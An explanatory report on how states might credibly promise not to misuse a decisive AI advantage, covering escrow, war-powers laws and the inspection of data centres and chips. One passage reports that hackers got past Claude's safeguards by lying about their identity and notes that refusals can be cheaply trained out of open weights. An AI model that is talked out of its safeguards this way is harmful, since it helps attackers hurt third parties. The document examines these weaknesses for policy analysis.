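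Patell and Guest find one situation in which the deposit would also reveal motive. An aggressive state may fear that its rival will catch up and threaten it if it doesn't use its advantage. Suppose it therefore counts holding back as a loss of 30, and the deposit is 130. If it makes the deposit, it ends up 30 worse off whether it attacks or holds back. If it refuses, it faces a war that leaves it only 20 worse off, so it refuses. A restrained state would still make the deposit, so the rival could tell the two apart.

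Tied hands could in theory work as well as escrow. If the penalty to the United States for breaking a public pledge were more than 100, even an aggressive government would keep it. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments might want to punish the United States but be too weak to do so. With escrow, the assets have already left the country's hands, so the punishment depends less on how voters or other governments react.

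Escrow also has problems. If the United States gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can wait and attack the next day. The deposit may also stop deterring an attack. If AI made the country ten times richer, losing 120 might hurt only as much as losing 12 does now, and domination would be worth it again. And a state strong enough to crush its rival might be strong enough to take the deposit back by force, although it would have to strike its rival and seize the deposit at the same time.

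Computing power might solve the problem of timing. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If it attacked, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Amodei treats foreign governments' ability to seize data centres as a danger, but in this proposal that ability makes the promise believable. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

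### Laws, successors and partial reassurance

Laws can outlast the leader who accepts them, so they partly address the type-shift problem. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could strengthen its control over the decision to use force. A president planning a surprise attack would then have to consult people who might object, or visibly break the law.

Leaders can often avoid such laws, however. The War Powers Resolution limits how long a president can continue hostilities without approval from Congress, but in 2011 the US government argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities. A bill proposed in 2014 would have covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-enabled weapons might be over sooner and involve no soldiers. New rules could also alarm a rival. If the Pentagon announced stricter oversight of secret weapons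 designed with AI, foreign governments might conclude that it would soon have such weapons.

Even a small chance that American aims will change can lead a rival to attack. Suppose the rival would lose 200 units if it were dominated and 20 if it went to war now. If no penalty would deter a more aggressive American government from dominating it, waiting is the better choice only if the chance of such a government is 10% or less. At 15%, the rival's expected loss from waiting is 30, so it would attack even if it fully trusted the current president.

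Real governments would be less certain that the danger existed. A rival might see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it to dominate. The chance of domination would then be 15%, with the same expected loss of 30. If American restraint persuaded the rival that the chance of the United States using its advantage this way was only 30%, the chance of domination would fall to 9% and the expected loss to 18. The rival would then prefer to wait, even though it still saw a substantial risk that the United States would abuse its power.

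For this reason, Patell and Guest think that several weak measures might be enough when combined. Diplomacy could be one of them. A government can easily give private assurances it doesn't mean, but regular talks give each government a chance to notice when the other's aims are changing.

A stronger measure would be to make abuse impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help attack another country. Developers don't yet know how to do this reliably. The GTG-1002 hackers got past Claude's safeguards by lying about who they were, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing. A rival would also have to check that the United States had no other system without these limits.

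### What inspectors could check

Verification can test a specific claim about how someone is using AI, such as that a data centre is serving customers and not training a banned model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. It considers only their technical feasibility, not whether governments would accept them.

They expect that inspectors could police data centres that a government has declared. The inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If still unsure, they could have the chips switched off. Tracking new chips also looks feasible because so few companies make the essential parts. Only three make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors.

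Finding hidden chips is much harder. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch's search for large data centres located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch traced many more to a company, but hundreds of thousands or even millions still have no known owner. A government that secretly held 200,000 of these could split them among 20 sites of 10,000 each, near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect.

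Checks on what the chips are doing are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would record a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of everything that passed through. The owner would keep the original data, and an inspector could later pick records at random and have them checked in a secure facility without seeing the owner's secrets.

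If the owner misreported one record in every thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If the owner misreported one in ten thousand, that chance would fall to about 27%. Inspectors could therefore miss a small but dangerous misuse unless they checked many more records.

The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it harder to send the results of a secret computation out of the data centre through the cables, but it would not directly stop the computation. It also could not detect a data centre that the government had never declared.

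Governments may get practical experience sooner from export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres, which are relatively established, and a new method in which officials ask a buyer at short notice to return randomly chosen chips. A buyer who had smuggled those chips to another country would struggle to produce them. Officials can also compare a buyer's stated use of its chips with its line of business. The paper suggests that governments could use export enforcement to test methods for wider AI agreements. Trump and Xi's talks in 2026 produced no public plan for such checks.

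A government's willingness to accept inspection is some evidence of its aims. Suppose 60% of peaceful governments would accept inspectors and only 30% of hostile ones would. An observer who initially put the chance that a government was hostile at 20% should lower it to 11% if the government accepted and raise it to 30% if it refused. The change is modest because a peaceful government may refuse to protect military or commercial secrets, and a hostile one may accept because it has a hidden site or plans to wait.

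Inspectors who find nothing wrong at a data centre can report only on its present use. Its operators could start training a banned model the day after the inspectors leave, or after an election. Permanent monitoring would give other governments some warning, because they would know if the inspectors lost access. A government might have an innocent reason for expelling inspectors, but its rivals would have to prepare for the possibility that it did not.
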